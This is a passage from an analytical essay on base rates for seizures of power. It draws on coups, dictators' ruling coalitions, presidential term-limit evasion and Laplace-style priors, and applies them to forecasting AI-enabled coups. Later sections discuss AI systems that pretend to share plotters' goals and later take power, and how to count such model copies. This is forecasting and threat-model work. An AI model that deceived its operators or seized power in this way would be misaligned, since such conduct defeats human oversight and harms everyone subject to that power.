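Svolik counts 316 authoritarian leaders who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008, excluding natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions. The manner of exit is clear for 303 of them. Regime insiders removed 205 of these, or 68%. Popular uprisings removed 32, another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise, assassins killed 20 and foreign powers removed 16. Depending on how many of the 13 unclear cases involved insiders, the insider share of all 316 exits is between 65% and 69%.

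The 68% leaves out every dictator who died naturally or retired. McGovern (2016), in *Dictators Who Dominate*, reports from Svolik's data that roughly two thirds of all dictators lost power unconstitutionally. Two thirds of 68% is about 45%, which would mean that insiders removed nearly half of all dictators.

That looks too high. The underlying data list 708 tenures, of which 641 had ended by the close of 2008, and 205 is 32% of 641. Excluding 59 caretakers, who held office for a fixed interim period, raises the figure to 35%. With the same exclusion, about 54% of dictators lost power unconstitutionally. The 68% is solid, but multiplying it by a second published share is valid only if the two have compatible denominators.

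Even 32% is far above any yearly rate of successful coups. The reason is an identity:

removals per ruler = (removals per year of rule) × (years of rule per ruler)

McGovern gives an average tenure of 7.2 years. If that average covers all 708 tenures, they add up to about 5,100 years of rule, and the 205 removals come to 4.0 per 100 years. Multiplying 4.0% by 7.2 gives 29%, which matches removals as a share of all 708 tenures, including the unfinished ones. The share per ruler is higher than the yearly rate only because it adds up the risk over all the years of a tenure.

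The share of rulers removed by insiders also depends on how often rulers leave for other reasons. Suppose insiders remove rulers at a constant hazard of 4% a year, and all other exits, such as deaths and elections, have a combined hazard of 10%. Insiders then account for 4 / (4 + 10), or 29%, of all exits. If better medicine and fewer elections cut the other hazard to 4%, the insiders' share rises to 50%, although the yearly risk from insiders is unchanged. Comparing this share between two periods can therefore suggest that the frequency of coups has changed when only the other exits have.

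#### Short tenures count too much

Every tenure counts once, whether it lasted a week or forty years, so unstable countries weigh more heavily in the average. Bolivia and Haiti make up 49 of the 708 tenures, or 7%, though they are two of the 135 countries.

In one hypothetical country, a single dictator rules for 40 years and dies in office. In another, ten dictators rule for four years each, and insiders topple eight of them. Insiders have toppled 8 of the 11 rulers, or 73%. But someone who picks a country and a date at random has only a 40% chance (32 of 80 years) of finding a ruler whom insiders will topple, because the dictator who dies in office rules for half of those years.

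Forecasters nearly always ask about rulers already in power, so the 40% is closer to what they want. The real distribution is lopsided in the same way. The median dictator in Svolik's data lasted three and a half years, about half the average of 7.2, and McGovern reports that roughly 10% lasted 20 years or more. That tenth must account for at least 28% of all the years of rule (0.10 × 20 / 7.2). A yearly hazard correctly weights each reign by its length. Estimating the hazard separately for new and long-serving rulers is better still, since many new rulers have yet to secure their position.

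The ruler is still a useful unit for some questions. If the danger comes mainly from each new leader trying to consolidate power, a country with ten leaders in a decade has had ten occasions for it, which a count of years would not show. The ruler also suits forecasts about one person, such as whether a newly installed president will leave office on schedule.

### The dictator and the ruling coalition

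Insiders matter so much because no dictator can rule without other people's support. Svolik uses the term ruling coalition for the people who support a dictator and, together with the dictator, hold enough power to keep the regime in place. When Bashar al-Assad became president of Syria in 2000, for example, he relied on a coalition of officers, businessmen and party officials that his father had assembled.

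Svolik (2009), in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, models the relationship between a dictator and allies as a conflict in which the dictator wants to take power from the allies. No court can enforce an agreement to share power, so the allies' only real deterrent is the threat of a coup. Because a coup might fail and the allies cannot be sure what the dictator is doing in secret, they may let a modest power grab pass. Each successful grab weakens the allies, until they can no longer threaten the dictator.

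This produces two kinds of dictatorship. In a contested autocracy, the allies can still remove the ruler, so the ruler has to take account of them. In an established autocracy, the ruler has become too powerful for the allies to remove. Svolik's examples of established autocrats include Stalin after the purges, Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi. None of them fell to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign occupation ended Saddam's rule and an uprising ended Gaddafi's. Regular meetings of a politburo or a junta make it harder for a ruler to become established, because they let the allies see what the ruler is doing and provide a public sign when the ruler stops sharing power.

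McGovern describes how the escape happens in practice. A ruler can keep allies loyal by sharing the spoils, but only until the money runs short or a better patron appears. A ruler can also purge them, which makes a coup more likely at first but much less likely later if the ruler survives. Stalin defeated Leon Trotsky's faction of the Communist Party, then Nikolai Bukharin's, and then eliminated much of the old revolutionary guard. Their replacements had no power base of their own and depended on him.

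Svolik's "insiders" include anyone from the government or the security forces, a wider group than the ruling coalition. A coup by junior officers therefore counts as removal by insiders even if those officers never had a say in government. Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz separate coups "from above", by leading officers within the elite, from coups "from below", by lower and middle ranks who challenge the elite. More than 62% of coups between 1946 and 2010 were regime-changing, according to The Loop's *Dictators beware! Creating nominally democratic institutions won’t prevent your overthrow*. In many of the 205 cases, the coalition probably lost power along with its ruler, so the figure is best read as an upper limit on how often coalitions discipline the person they put in charge.

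### Removal and escape

A ruling coalition can remove its ruler, or the ruler can escape its control. These are different events and need different base rates. Datasets on coups and leaders record removals well but hardly record escapes, which, like self-coups, leave the same person in office.

A ruler's escape from his coalition's control is the closer parallel to an AI-enabled seizure of power. A president who could replace soldiers and officials with AI, as Forethought warns, would escape that control as Stalin did, but without having to frighten new subordinates into obedience. Removal by insiders is nearly the opposite case, because it usually shows that the ruler still depended on other people and that they could still act against him.

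The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Suppose that every ruler attempts four power grabs, that each has a 60% chance of going unpunished, and that the allies remove the ruler if one fails. Then 13% of rulers (0.6⁴) keep office and 87% lose it. If a new technology raises the chance for each grab to 80%, the share who keep office rises to 41% and the share removed falls to 59%. A forecaster who tracked only coups against sitting rulers would see fewer coups and might conclude that the danger had fallen.

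The parallel is weaker when the person seizing power starts outside the government or as one general among many. They first have to remove whoever is in charge, and a base rate of removals is relevant to that step. They then have to hold power without the usual allies, which is where the rate of escape applies. Multiplying the historical chances of a successful coup and of escape would treat the two steps as independent, but a technology that replaces accomplices would probably help with both.

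Longevity gives a crude estimate of how often rulers escape. If the 10% of dictators who last 20 years or more had all escaped and nobody else had, the rate would be 10% per ruler, or about 1.4 escapes per 100 years of rule, roughly a third of the rate at which insiders remove rulers. This proxy can overcount, because a king can reign for decades while sharing power with a large family, and it can undercount, because an established autocrat can die young. It also leaves out elected leaders who escape courts and legislatures, since Svolik's data cover only dictatorships.

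The Historical Regimes Data come closer to a direct count. They cover democracies as well as autocracies and include self-coups among 14 ways a regime can end. Where informal rules matter more than written ones, Djuve and colleagues also treat a dramatic change in the supporting coalition as a sign that the regime has changed. But many escapes have no date, so a dataset of dated events will miss a ruler who never does anything dramatic enough to mark the start of a new regime. Kuehn, Llanos and Richter (2026) argue that one person often accumulates authority in small steps, in democracies as well as dictatorships, and that fixed regime labels obscure the process.

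#### Does a large coalition protect against escape?

A ruler can arguably break free of fifty powerful people more easily than of five, though one might expect the opposite. Anyone who resists a power grab risks prison or worse, while everyone in the coalition benefits if it fails, so each member of a large group can leave the resistance to somebody else.

The simplest version supposes that one objector is enough to stop the ruler. Let stopping the grab be worth b to each of n members, and let resisting cost c to whoever does it. A member who resists gets b − c. A member who holds back gets b as long as at least one of the others resists. If each member holds back with probability q, that happens with probability 1 − qⁿ⁻¹. Members are willing to leave the matter to chance only when the two options are equally good, which requires qⁿ⁻¹ = c/b. The probability that nobody resists is then

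qⁿ = (c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If the harm from resisting is a fifth of the benefit, the chance that nobody resists is 4% in a coalition of two, 13% in a coalition of five and 18% in a coalition of twenty. The power grab gets easier as the coalition grows, although most of the increase in that chance comes with the first few extra members.

One objector seldom stops a dictator in practice, and a large coalition may control more regiments and ministries than a small one. The ruler then has more people to defeat, which could outweigh the members' temptation to hold back. This depends heavily on whether the members can act together. Kaire (2022), in *Can't coalesce, can't constrain*, argues that elites who lack cohesion can lose their influence over a dictator even when power is widely shared. For example, twenty rivals who distrust each other may be a weaker check than five officers from the same academy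 class.

The coalition is in principle the right unit for a question about escape, because it is what the ruler escapes from, but it is awkward to count. Its membership is partly secret and changes without announcement. A rate of escapes per coalition would also treat all coalitions as equal, though one can offer many times more resistance than another. Researchers can measure some of these differences. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, has published a policy brief on how the nature of a regime's support coalition affects the regime's survival. For a forecast about AI, the most important measurement is how many people could still stop the ruler by refusing to cooperate, and that number could fall while the coalition's official membership stays the same.

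## Counting by potential plotters and by attempts

Every seizure of power starts with somebody who decides to try, so a forecaster can also count the people who might. That person has to be in a position to seize power, want to, try, and succeed. The expected number of seizures in a period is then

seizures = (people who could) × (share of them who want to) × (share of those who try) × (share of attempts that succeed)

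Good historical records exist only for attempts and successes. Even the Cline Center's registry, which includes foiled conspiracies, leaves out anyone who never got as far as a plot, such as a general who considered a coup and decided against it.

Potential plotters occasionally disclose ambitions they did not act on. Jerry Rawlings, a flight lieutenant in Ghana's air force, tried to seize power in 1979 and failed. He narrowly escaped execution when mutinous soldiers freed him, and he then overthrew the government. Much later, as president, he reached a term limit. He has since admitted that he wanted to stay, but says he did not try because he knew it would never succeed. The datasets include his coup, but his wish to stay in office is known only because he mentioned it.

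### How many people could seize power?

The pool of potential plotters has no agreed boundary. Baker and colleagues, who model coups as a coordination problem, call the people in their model "citizens" and add that they could equally be officers, political elites, organised opposition groups or the general population. Their model can leave this open because it uses only the fraction of the pool that joins a coup, but calculating a rate per person requires the size of the pool.

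Take a hypothetical country with the average rate of successful coups, 3.5% a year, and suppose that each coup has one leader.

| Pool | Size | Chance per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| Top generals | 20 | 1 in 570 |
| All officers | 2,000 | 1 in 57,000 |
| All adults | 10 million | 1 in 290 million |

Adding people who would never lead a coup to the pool can make the rate per person as small as one likes. This doesn't change a forecast for the same country and pool, because multiplying the rate by the size of the pool always gives back 3.5%, but it does change a forecast for a different group. For ten executives at AI companies, the rate per general gives a 1.7% chance that one of them seizes power in a given year, while the rate per adult gives about one in 29 million. Forecasters can't tell from the historical record which rate is the better starting point.

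Data on who has led coups narrow the pool of potential plotters a little. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2023) identifies the leaders of 474 coups between 1950 and 2020. Soldiers led most of them and civilians only a small number. High-ranking officers are the largest group, but middle and lower ranks account for a substantial share, so a pool limited to generals would leave out many actual leaders, including Rawlings. The prospects for democracy after a coup also differ according to whether senior, mid-ranking or junior officers led it, and whether it succeeded.

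Still, the group that leads the most coups may not be the only one worth watching, and a group's share of coups differs from its rate of coups per member. Suppose that an army has 100 senior and 5,000 junior officers, and that over a long period the seniors lead five coups and the juniors three. The rate per senior officer is then more than 80 times the rate per junior officer. Calculating real rates would require the number of officers of each rank in each country and year.

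The potential plotter is still an appealing unit for analyzing new technology. If AI lets more people seize power, or lets one person do it without an army, the number of potential plotters rises. The coup rate per country-year would not reflect the change until the coups had happened.

### Plotters choose their moment

About half of all coup attempts succeed, which seems remarkably high for something so dangerous. Zhu Qi (2024), in *Power Dynamics and Coup Attempts*, explains it by selection: people launch a coup when they expect it to work. Let p be the chance of success, B the benefit of succeeding and C the cost of failing, which can mean prison, exile or death. If doing nothing is worth zero, a coup is worth attempting when

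p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

Zhu Qi treats B and C as roughly equal because neither can be measured, which gives a threshold of 50%. In Powell and Thyne's data up to 2023, 245 of 491 attempts succeeded, which is very close to that threshold.

The match is less impressive than it looks. A threshold is the lowest chance of success that plotters will accept, so if they all required 50% and judged their chances correctly, their average chance would be above 50%. Some must be overconfident or willing to accept worse odds. Zhu Qi allows for both, and gives Idi Amin as an example of a plotter with little to lose. Amin overthrew Uganda's president Milton Obote in 1971 while Obote was trying to remove him from his military command. If a plotter would lose L by doing nothing, the threshold falls to (C − L) / (B + C). If B and C are both 1 and L is 0.6, a 20% chance is enough.

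The success rate among people who chose to act is a poor guide to the chances of everyone who might have acted. Suppose a country has 100 potential plotters. Ninety would have a 5% chance of success and ten would have a 50% chance. If the gain from success is twice the loss from failure, an attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above one third. Only the ten try, and five of them succeed on average, if we ignore that they would get in each other's way. The success rate per attempt is 50%, but the average chance across all 100 is 9.5%.

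Now suppose a new technology adds 30 percentage points to everyone's chance. The ninety go from 5% to 35%, just over the threshold, and the ten go from 50% to 80%. All 100 now try, and 39.5 succeed on average. Seizures rise about eightfold, but the success rate per attempt falls from 50% to about 40%. Anyone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that seizing power had become harder. If the technology had added 20 points, the ninety would have stayed below the threshold, and successes would have risen only from five to seven. The outcome depends on how many people are just below the threshold, and the records don't include them.

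Plotters who wait for good odds would produce a stable success rate even if the difficulty of a coup changed a great deal. This weakens the argument that attempts are a good denominator because the share that succeed has stayed fairly stable over the decades.

Zhu Qi's data provide some evidence for selection. Military regimes account for 5.6% of country-years but over 22% of coup attempts, while dominant-party regimes account for 22.6% of country-years and 16.7% of attempts. This is roughly 16 attempts per 100 country-years in military regimes and 3 in dominant-party ones, yet the success rate is near 50% in both. We would expect few attempts and an ordinary success rate under strong parties if plotters there wait for an unusually good opening.

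Individual countries fit less well. By Powell and Thyne's definition, none of Venezuela's 13 attempts succeeded, whereas 9 of Haiti's 13 did. If each Venezuelan attempt had an even chance of success, the probability of 13 failures in a row would be one in 8,192. The formal test is also inconclusive. Zhu Qi estimates a correlation of 0.71 between the unmeasured factors behind attempts and those behind success, but the p-value is 0.445, so an estimate at least this far from zero would turn up nearly half the time even if the true correlation were zero. Zhu Qi considers the results strong support for a model with selection. That theory is plausible, but 491 attempts seem too few to test it.

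### Does easier success lead to more attempts?

The payoff rule implies that it does, for anyone whose chance rises past the threshold. The model by Baker and colleagues is useful here because it estimates attempts and success separately. But one of its assumptions rules out this implication, so the model can't confirm it.

The model is a global game, meaning that joining benefits a person only if enough others join, and each person has slightly different information about how many are needed. In the first stage, a coup attempt occurs if b, the average benefit participants would get from success, is positive. In the second, each potential participant receives a private, imprecise estimate of the regime's strength, θ, and joins if the estimate is low enough. The coup succeeds if the fraction who join is at least θ.

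The cost of taking part in a failed coup is fixed at 1. A person who believes that the chance of success is P is therefore undecided when P × b = (1 − P) × 1, or P = 1 / (1 + b). As the private estimates become nearly exact, this leads to a simple rule: the regime falls if

θ ≤ b / (1 + b)

If the benefit equals the cost of failure, regimes with a strength of up to 1/2 fall. If the benefit is three times the cost, regimes with a strength of up to 3/4 fall. A larger benefit therefore raises both the number of attempts and the chance that each one succeeds, because people will join even when the odds are worse.

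Regime strength works differently. It affects whether a coup succeeds, but it has no place in the condition for an attempt. Baker and colleagues use the estimated model to rerun history with changed conditions, over 5,076 country-years. (Their failures include foiled plots, so the success rates are on the low side.)

| Scenario | Country-years with an attempt | Failed | Successful | Success rate |
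|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 398 | 225 | 173 | 43% |
| More democracy, so a smaller prize | 370 | 207 | 163 | 44% |
| Weaker regimes | 398 | 198 | 200 | 50% |

In the model, weaker regimes produce 15.5% more successful coups from the same number of attempts, 398. Baker and colleagues point out that this number stays the same because of the model's assumption, so it is not evidence that plotters ignore their chances. If weaker regimes also attracted 10% more attempts with the same success rate, successes would rise by 27%, not 15.5%. The 15.5% figure is probably too low for a technology that makes seizures easier.

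Some measures can make coup attempts less likely but more likely to succeed. Powell (2012), in *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état*, expects that giving the army more money and equipment makes it less willing to attempt a coup but more capable of carrying one out. A ruler might instead set up rival security forces, which make a plot harder to coordinate. Powell's dissertation from the same year, *Coups and Conflict*, finds that such "coup-proofing" prevents coups. Baker and colleagues estimate that coup-proofing is associated with weaker regimes, but they note that this may be because governments in danger are the ones that adopt it.

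### Presidents at the end of their terms

The denominator can be counted for one group of potential power-seizers, presidents who reach a constitutional term limit. They must leave or find a way to stay. *The Law and Politics of Presidential Term Limit Evasion* (Versteeg, Horley and colleagues, 2020) covers every country that had presidential term limits at any point after 2000, apart from some very small or unusual cases. It identifies 234 occasions up to August 2018, in 106 countries, on which a president reached the limit, and examines what each president did.

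There were 60 attempts to get around the limit and 40 of them worked. That gives three rates:

- attempts per expiry: 60 / 234 = 26%
- successes per attempt: 40 / 60 = 67%
- successes per expiry: 40 / 234 = 17%

The essay's abstract gives the share who tried as "one-third", which is higher than the essay's own counts imply. Excluding the six of the 60 attempts that were meant to benefit a past or future president, the share is 23%. Versteeg and colleagues put the share at about half outside the strongest democracies.

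The 106 countries over nearly 19 years make about 2,000 country-years, so there were about 2 successful evasions per 100 country-years, close to the rate of irregular leadership changes in roughly the same period. It is debatable whether evasions belong in the same numerator, since none of the presidents ignored the constitution outright. Two thirds of the attempts used a constitutional amendment, and others relied on a new constitution, a friendly court, a loyal stand-in or a delayed election. Someone who defines a power seizure as a breach of the rules could exclude most of them. But a president who rewrites the rules to stay in office is doing much the same thing as a dictator who escapes the control of a ruling coalition.

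Even when the group can be counted, deciding what qualifies as an attempt takes judgement. Zambia's president Frederick Chiluba had a bill drafted but withdrew it the day before it was due in parliament, because he might lose the vote. Versteeg and colleagues count that as a failed attempt. They do not count the 2012 case in which supporters of Argentina's president Cristina Fernández de Kirchner floated a third term and large protests followed, because she took no steps herself. However, one of the essay's footnotes lists her among the presidents who tried. They also exclude Rawlings.

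Selection is easy to see in these data. Sixteen presidents tried to abolish term limits by amendment, and all succeeded. Fifteen asked for one more term, and eleven failed, even though asking for less should be easier. Versteeg and colleagues' explanation is that presidents who are sure of their power try to abolish the limits, while less secure presidents ask for a single extra term. The 67% therefore combines attempts that were almost certain to succeed with attempts that were unlikely to, and it would be a mistake to apply it to a president who has not yet decided whether to try.

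A president who abolishes term limits has no further expiry dates, so his country drops out of the denominator in later counts, while countries that respect their limits stay in. Over time, this lowers the measured rate of attempts.

More recent counts have no denominator. Grothe and Vaughan (2026), in *Overstaying Their Welcome*, a report for the democracy watchdog Freedom House, count at least 36 countries whose current leader has altered term limits or benefited from such a change. In 2025, six presidents moved to extend their time in office, including those of El Salvador, Chad and Cameroon. Because successful evaders stay in office for a long time (Cameroon's Paul Biya has ruled for over 40 years), this count of current leaders is a poor measure of how often a president who reaches the limit tries to stay. The rate of evasion may also have changed. According to Africa Center's *Term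 Limit Evasions and Coups in Africa* (2024), African presidents increasingly respected their limits between 2000 and 2015, but that trend has since reversed. A forecaster who uses the 26% should treat it as an average over two rather different periods.

### Ten actors

Suppose now that ten people are in a position to seize power during some period, that each has a 5% chance of trying, and that each attempt has a 40% chance of success. Each person then has a 2% chance of seizing power. If the ten are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

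1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.4)¹⁰ = 1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18.3%

The chance of at least one *attempt* is 40%. This assumes that these people act independently, which is hard to believe because they watch each other and live through the same events.

Rivalry between plotters can lower or raise the chance of a successful seizure. Two simultaneous attempts might make each other fail, so that an attempt can succeed only if nobody else tries. The chance of exactly one attempt is 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹, or 31.5%, and if 40% of lone attempts succeed, the chance of a successful seizure is 12.6%. But someone who fears that a rival will strike first has a reason to move early, as Amin did against Obote. If that fear doubles everyone's chance of trying, and attempts don't interfere with each other, the chance of at least one success rises to 33.5%.

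One attempt can also set off others. Grothe and Vaughan describe how Guinea's president Alpha Condé used a new constitution to win a third term in 2020, and the army overthrew him the following year. Suppose that any attempt among the ten raises the chance that each of the others tries to 20%. An actor who waits at first then has a 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% chance of seizing power in the second round. The chance that nobody ever succeeds has two parts. Nobody may try in the first round, which has a probability of 0.95¹⁰. Or somebody tries and everyone who tries in either round fails, which has a probability of

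(0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.92)¹⁰ − (0.95 × 0.92)¹⁰ = 0.904¹⁰ − 0.874¹⁰

The two parts add up to 70.3%, which leaves a 29.7% chance of at least one success.

Shared causes usually lower the chance of at least one success, as they do for coups in different countries. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a breakthrough gives all ten people an opening, and that nobody tries without one. If the breakthrough happens, each person has a 50% chance of trying, and each attempt has a 40% chance of succeeding. Each person's overall chance of trying is still 5%, but the chance of at least one success is now 0.1 × (1 − 0.8¹⁰), or 8.9%.

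| Assumption | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| Independent actors | 18% |
| Simultaneous attempts wreck each other | 13% |
| Fear of rivals doubles the chance of trying | 34% |
| One attempt encourages others | 30% |
| A shared breakthrough opens the way for all | 9% |

If each of the ten has a 2% chance of succeeding, dependence alone can only move the chance that at least one succeeds between 2%, when they all succeed in exactly the same circumstances, and 20%, when no two ever succeed together. Independence gives about 18%, which is already close to the top of that range. The 30% and 34% are higher only because imitation and fear also raised the individual chances. If the 5% comes from historical data, which already include copycats and pre-emptive strikes, adding a further increase for them counts them twice.

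### Who the actors would be for AI

Forethought names leaders of frontier AI projects, heads of state and military officials as the groups most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup. Term-limit data exist for heads of state and coup data for officers, but the people who run AI companies have, as a group, never controlled anything comparable, so their rate has to be estimated from other evidence.

Who is on the list matters more than how long it is. Doubling the list from ten actors to twenty, with the same chances as in the example, would raise the total from 18.3% to 33%. Adding 100 engineers to the original ten actors would raise it only to 18.7% if each engineer had a 0.1% chance of trying and a 5% chance of success. The edges of the pool can therefore stay fairly vague, provided that the forecast includes the most dangerous people and treats them separately. Using one average rate for everybody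 brings back the problem of the 20 generals and the 10 million adults.

The list of potential plotters also has to match the event being counted. If the event is the seizure of any state, the list should include every head of state. Forethought thinks a successful coup in the country leading in AI could let the plotters take control of the rest of the world. For a global takeover of that kind, the list would include only people in one or two countries.

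Each person's chance of trying to seize power is not fixed either. Forethought suggests that leaders might contemplate it only if they see a clear opportunity. If so, safeguards would reduce attempts as well as successes. In the ten-actor example, halving the chance of trying to 2.5% and the chance of success to 20% cuts the total risk from 18.3% to 4.9%. Halving only the chance of success cuts it to 9.6%. Removing safeguards would raise both chances, so a forecaster who adjusted only the success rate would underestimate the increase in risk.

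AI systems are the hardest to count. Forethought warns that plotters could unwittingly use AI systems that only pretend to share their goals and later take power for themselves. If such systems count as potential plotters, the pool might contain millions of copies of a single model. Treating the copies as independent would make a takeover look almost certain even if each copy had only a tiny chance of attempting one. But copies with the same hidden goal would tend to act, or hold back, together, so it is more accurate to count them as one actor than as millions.

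## Estimating a rate when the event has rarely or never happened

For an AI-enabled coup or a world takeover, dividing the number of past events by the exposure gives a rate of zero, whether exposure is counted in years, rulers, attempts or any other unit. That is too low, because an event that has never happened can still happen. A forecaster needs a way to get a small but positive probability from a record with no events.

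### Laplace's rule and the Jeffreys prior

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen every day so far. Suppose each unit of exposure has the same unknown chance p of containing the event. Laplace started by treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This is a prior, a probability distribution that describes our beliefs before we look at the record.

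If we knew p, the chance of n quiet units in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging this over all values of p gives

∫₀¹ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same calculation, the chance of n + m quiet units in a row is 1 / (n + m + 1). Dividing the second result by the first gives the chance that the next m units are quiet, given that the first n were. It is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). The chance of at least one event in the next m units is therefore

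P = 1 − (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) = m / (n + m + 1)

For a single unit this is 1 / (n + 2), which is Laplace's rule of succession for an event that has never happened. It equals the ordinary frequency after adding two imaginary units to the record, one with the event and one without.

The Jeffreys prior puts more weight on values of p near 0 and 1, with a density proportional to 1/√(p(1 − p)). It is equivalent to adding half a unit with an event and half a unit without one to the record. After n units with no event, the estimated chance of an event in the next unit is 0.5 / (n + 1), which is about half of Laplace's figure when n is large.

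Statisticians have not settled on one prior. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, prefer Laplace's prior among those meant to express ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* instead recommends using whatever information is available, because different priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting advice.

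The rule of three, which both papers discuss, gives an upper limit of about 3/n for p after n units with no event. If p were higher, n units would pass without an event less than 5% of the time. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns against using such a limit as a cautious estimate, because it can make the results of later calculations less cautious.

### Eight years in the United States

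If nobody has successfully seized power in the United States since 1789, when the first president took office, what is the chance that somebody will in the next eight years?

| Exposure | Past units (n) | Units ahead (m) | Laplace | Jeffreys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 2,844 | 96 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Years | 237 | 8 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
| Four-year terms | 59 | 2 | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| Technological transitions, if there have been ten | 10 | 1 | 8% | 4.5% |
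| Technological transitions, if there have been three | 3 | 1 | 20% | 12.5% |

Months, years and terms give almost the same answer. Going from years to months multiplies both n and m by twelve, and only the 1 in the denominator stays the same. The unit size would matter if a forecaster measured the past in years and the future in months, which would give 96 / 334, or 29%. If both use the same unit, the answer depends almost entirely on the ratio of future to past. That ratio is about 3% for eight future years and 237 past years, but a third for one future transition and three past ones.

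Three transitions in 237 years is one every 79 years. Counting in years gives a 25% chance of a seizure in the next 79 years, close to the 20% that counting transitions gives for one transition, so the calculation doesn't treat a transition as especially dangerous. The estimates for the next eight years differ because a forecaster who counts transitions expects one in that period, and therefore as much opportunity for a seizure as in the previous 79 years. If the transition might not arrive within eight years, the 20% applies only to the cases where it does. The forecaster must also decide which past changes count as transitions, and counting ten instead of three cuts the estimate by more than half.

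Replacing Laplace's prior with the Jeffreys prior lowers every estimate but doesn't close the gap between counting transitions and counting years. The risk estimated from three transitions is about six times the risk estimated from 237 years under Laplace's prior, and nearly eight times under the Jeffreys prior.

### Removing the unit size altogether

Unit size matters more when the record contains only a few units. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, imagine two seismologists who have watched a region for ten years without an earthquake and want the risk for the next ten. One treats the decade as a single unit and gets 1/3. The other counts ten separate years and gets 10/21, or 48%. They disagree because they unknowingly started from different priors. The first prior implied a 50% chance of an earthquake in a decade, and the second implied 91%.

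The remedy is to divide time into ever smaller pieces, until the extra 1 in Laplace's formula no longer matters. If T is the length of the quiet record and t is the length of the forecast, the chance of at least one event becomes

P = 1 − (1 + t/T)⁻¹ = t / (T + t)

Both seismologists now get 50%. The American figure stays at 3.3%, but the estimated chance of a seizure at the next transition, after three without one, rises from 20% to 25%. The 25% isn't obviously better because, although time can be divided as finely as one likes, half a transition may not offer half the opportunity to seize power.

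The rule also covers rare events that have happened before. After S events in a fixed period T, the chance of at least one more in the next period of length t is 1 − (1 + t/T)^−(S+1). If the forecaster starts the record at the first known event, the exponent is −S, because a record chosen that way was bound to contain one event.

Sevilla and Erdil derive the general version from a prior on the hazard that has the same form in any unit of time. That prior gives no usable answer when S is zero, so they add one imaginary event. They acknowledge that this makes the rule overestimate the rate when there is good reason to expect a long wait, and that it is unsuitable when the forecast period is much longer than the record.

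### Starting from a better guess

Laplace's prior implies a 50% chance of the event in the first unit. If the unit is a year, that means a 50% chance of a successful seizure of power in the United States in 1789. The long record since then has mostly corrected for this assumption, but a record of only three transitions without a seizure would correct for it much less.

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) addresses the same problem for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well and as cheaply as a person. Davidson counted 64 years of research without AGI, from 1956 to 2020. For the 16 years to the end of 2036, Laplace's rule gives a probability of 16 / 81, or 20%. But in 1956 the same rule would have given a 91% chance of AGI within ten years, which is absurd for such an ambitious project.

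Davidson's solution was to replace the 50% with a "first-trial probability" taken from comparable cases. If that probability is 1/N and the prior still contains one imaginary event, the formula becomes

P = m / (N + n + m − 1)

With N = 2 this is Laplace's rule. Davidson preferred 1/300 per year, within a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He based this on comparisons that included ambitious technologies that scientific fields had set out to build, and notable mathematical conjectures, of which about 1 in 170 is solved in a given year. Raising N from 2 to 300 lowers the chance of AGI by 2036 from 20% to 4%. Davidson called the result a semi-informative prior because it uses some background knowledge but no information about how close researchers are to AGI.

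Davidson then tried other kinds of exposure, first counting each 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI as a trial, and then each 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system.

| Trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| One calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| 1% more computing power | 2% | 15% | 22% |

For researcher-years, Davidson set the first-trial probability so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, the average for American research since 1930, would get the same forecast as it would if each calendar year were a trial. The number of AI papers had been growing by about 11% a year, so AI research had more trials per year than a typical field and got a higher estimate. The estimate for computing power was higher still because Davidson expected chips to get cheaper and spending to rise. Davidson combined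 the three kinds of trial, gave some weight to AGI being impossible, and reached a central estimate of 8%, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

This forecast dates from 2021 and is now out of date. The method left out how capable AI systems were, and Davidson thought this made its near-term figures too high, since the best systems of the time fell far short of AGI. By December 2026, *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) had described frontier systems as superhuman at solving open mathematical problems, so the same omission now probably makes the figures too low. The comparison between kinds of trial is still useful, because changing the kind of trial nearly quadrupled the central estimate while the history of AI stayed the same.

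Three transitions provide so little evidence that the result of Davidson's formula depends heavily on the first-trial probability. Lowering that probability from 50% to 10% cuts the risk for the next transition from 20% to 7.7%. With American years as the unit, the same change cuts the eight-year risk only from 3.3% to 3.1%. Someone who relies on transitions therefore has to justify the first-trial probability as well as the count.

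A commenter on *Grokking Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, an explanation of the method, objects that a "first trial" isn't clearly defined and so has no sensible probability. Davidson replies to this kind of objection that the trials needn't be real. They are a way to construct a distribution over how much time, research or computing power the event will take, and one can judge that distribution directly. This reply works better for research years than for technological transitions, where people dispute even the amount of past exposure.

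#### A test on mathematical conjectures

In *Measure is unceasing* (2023), the forecaster Nuño Sempere set up a test of Laplace's rule on 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures. The only input was the number of years since each conjecture was posed. The rule predicted that mathematicians would solve 6 to 16 of them within three years and 11 to 24 within five (both 90% intervals).

The three-year period ended around the start of 2026. djbinder reports that later that year, AI systems and people using them solved dozens of open problems within a few months, including the Riemann hypothesis. Some of these may not be on Sempere's list, so the five-year prediction could still turn out right. But using calendar years as the denominator gave no reason to expect such a burst, because 2026 counted the same as any other year. A count of attempts to solve each problem would have risen with the use of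 AI.

### Allowing for "never"

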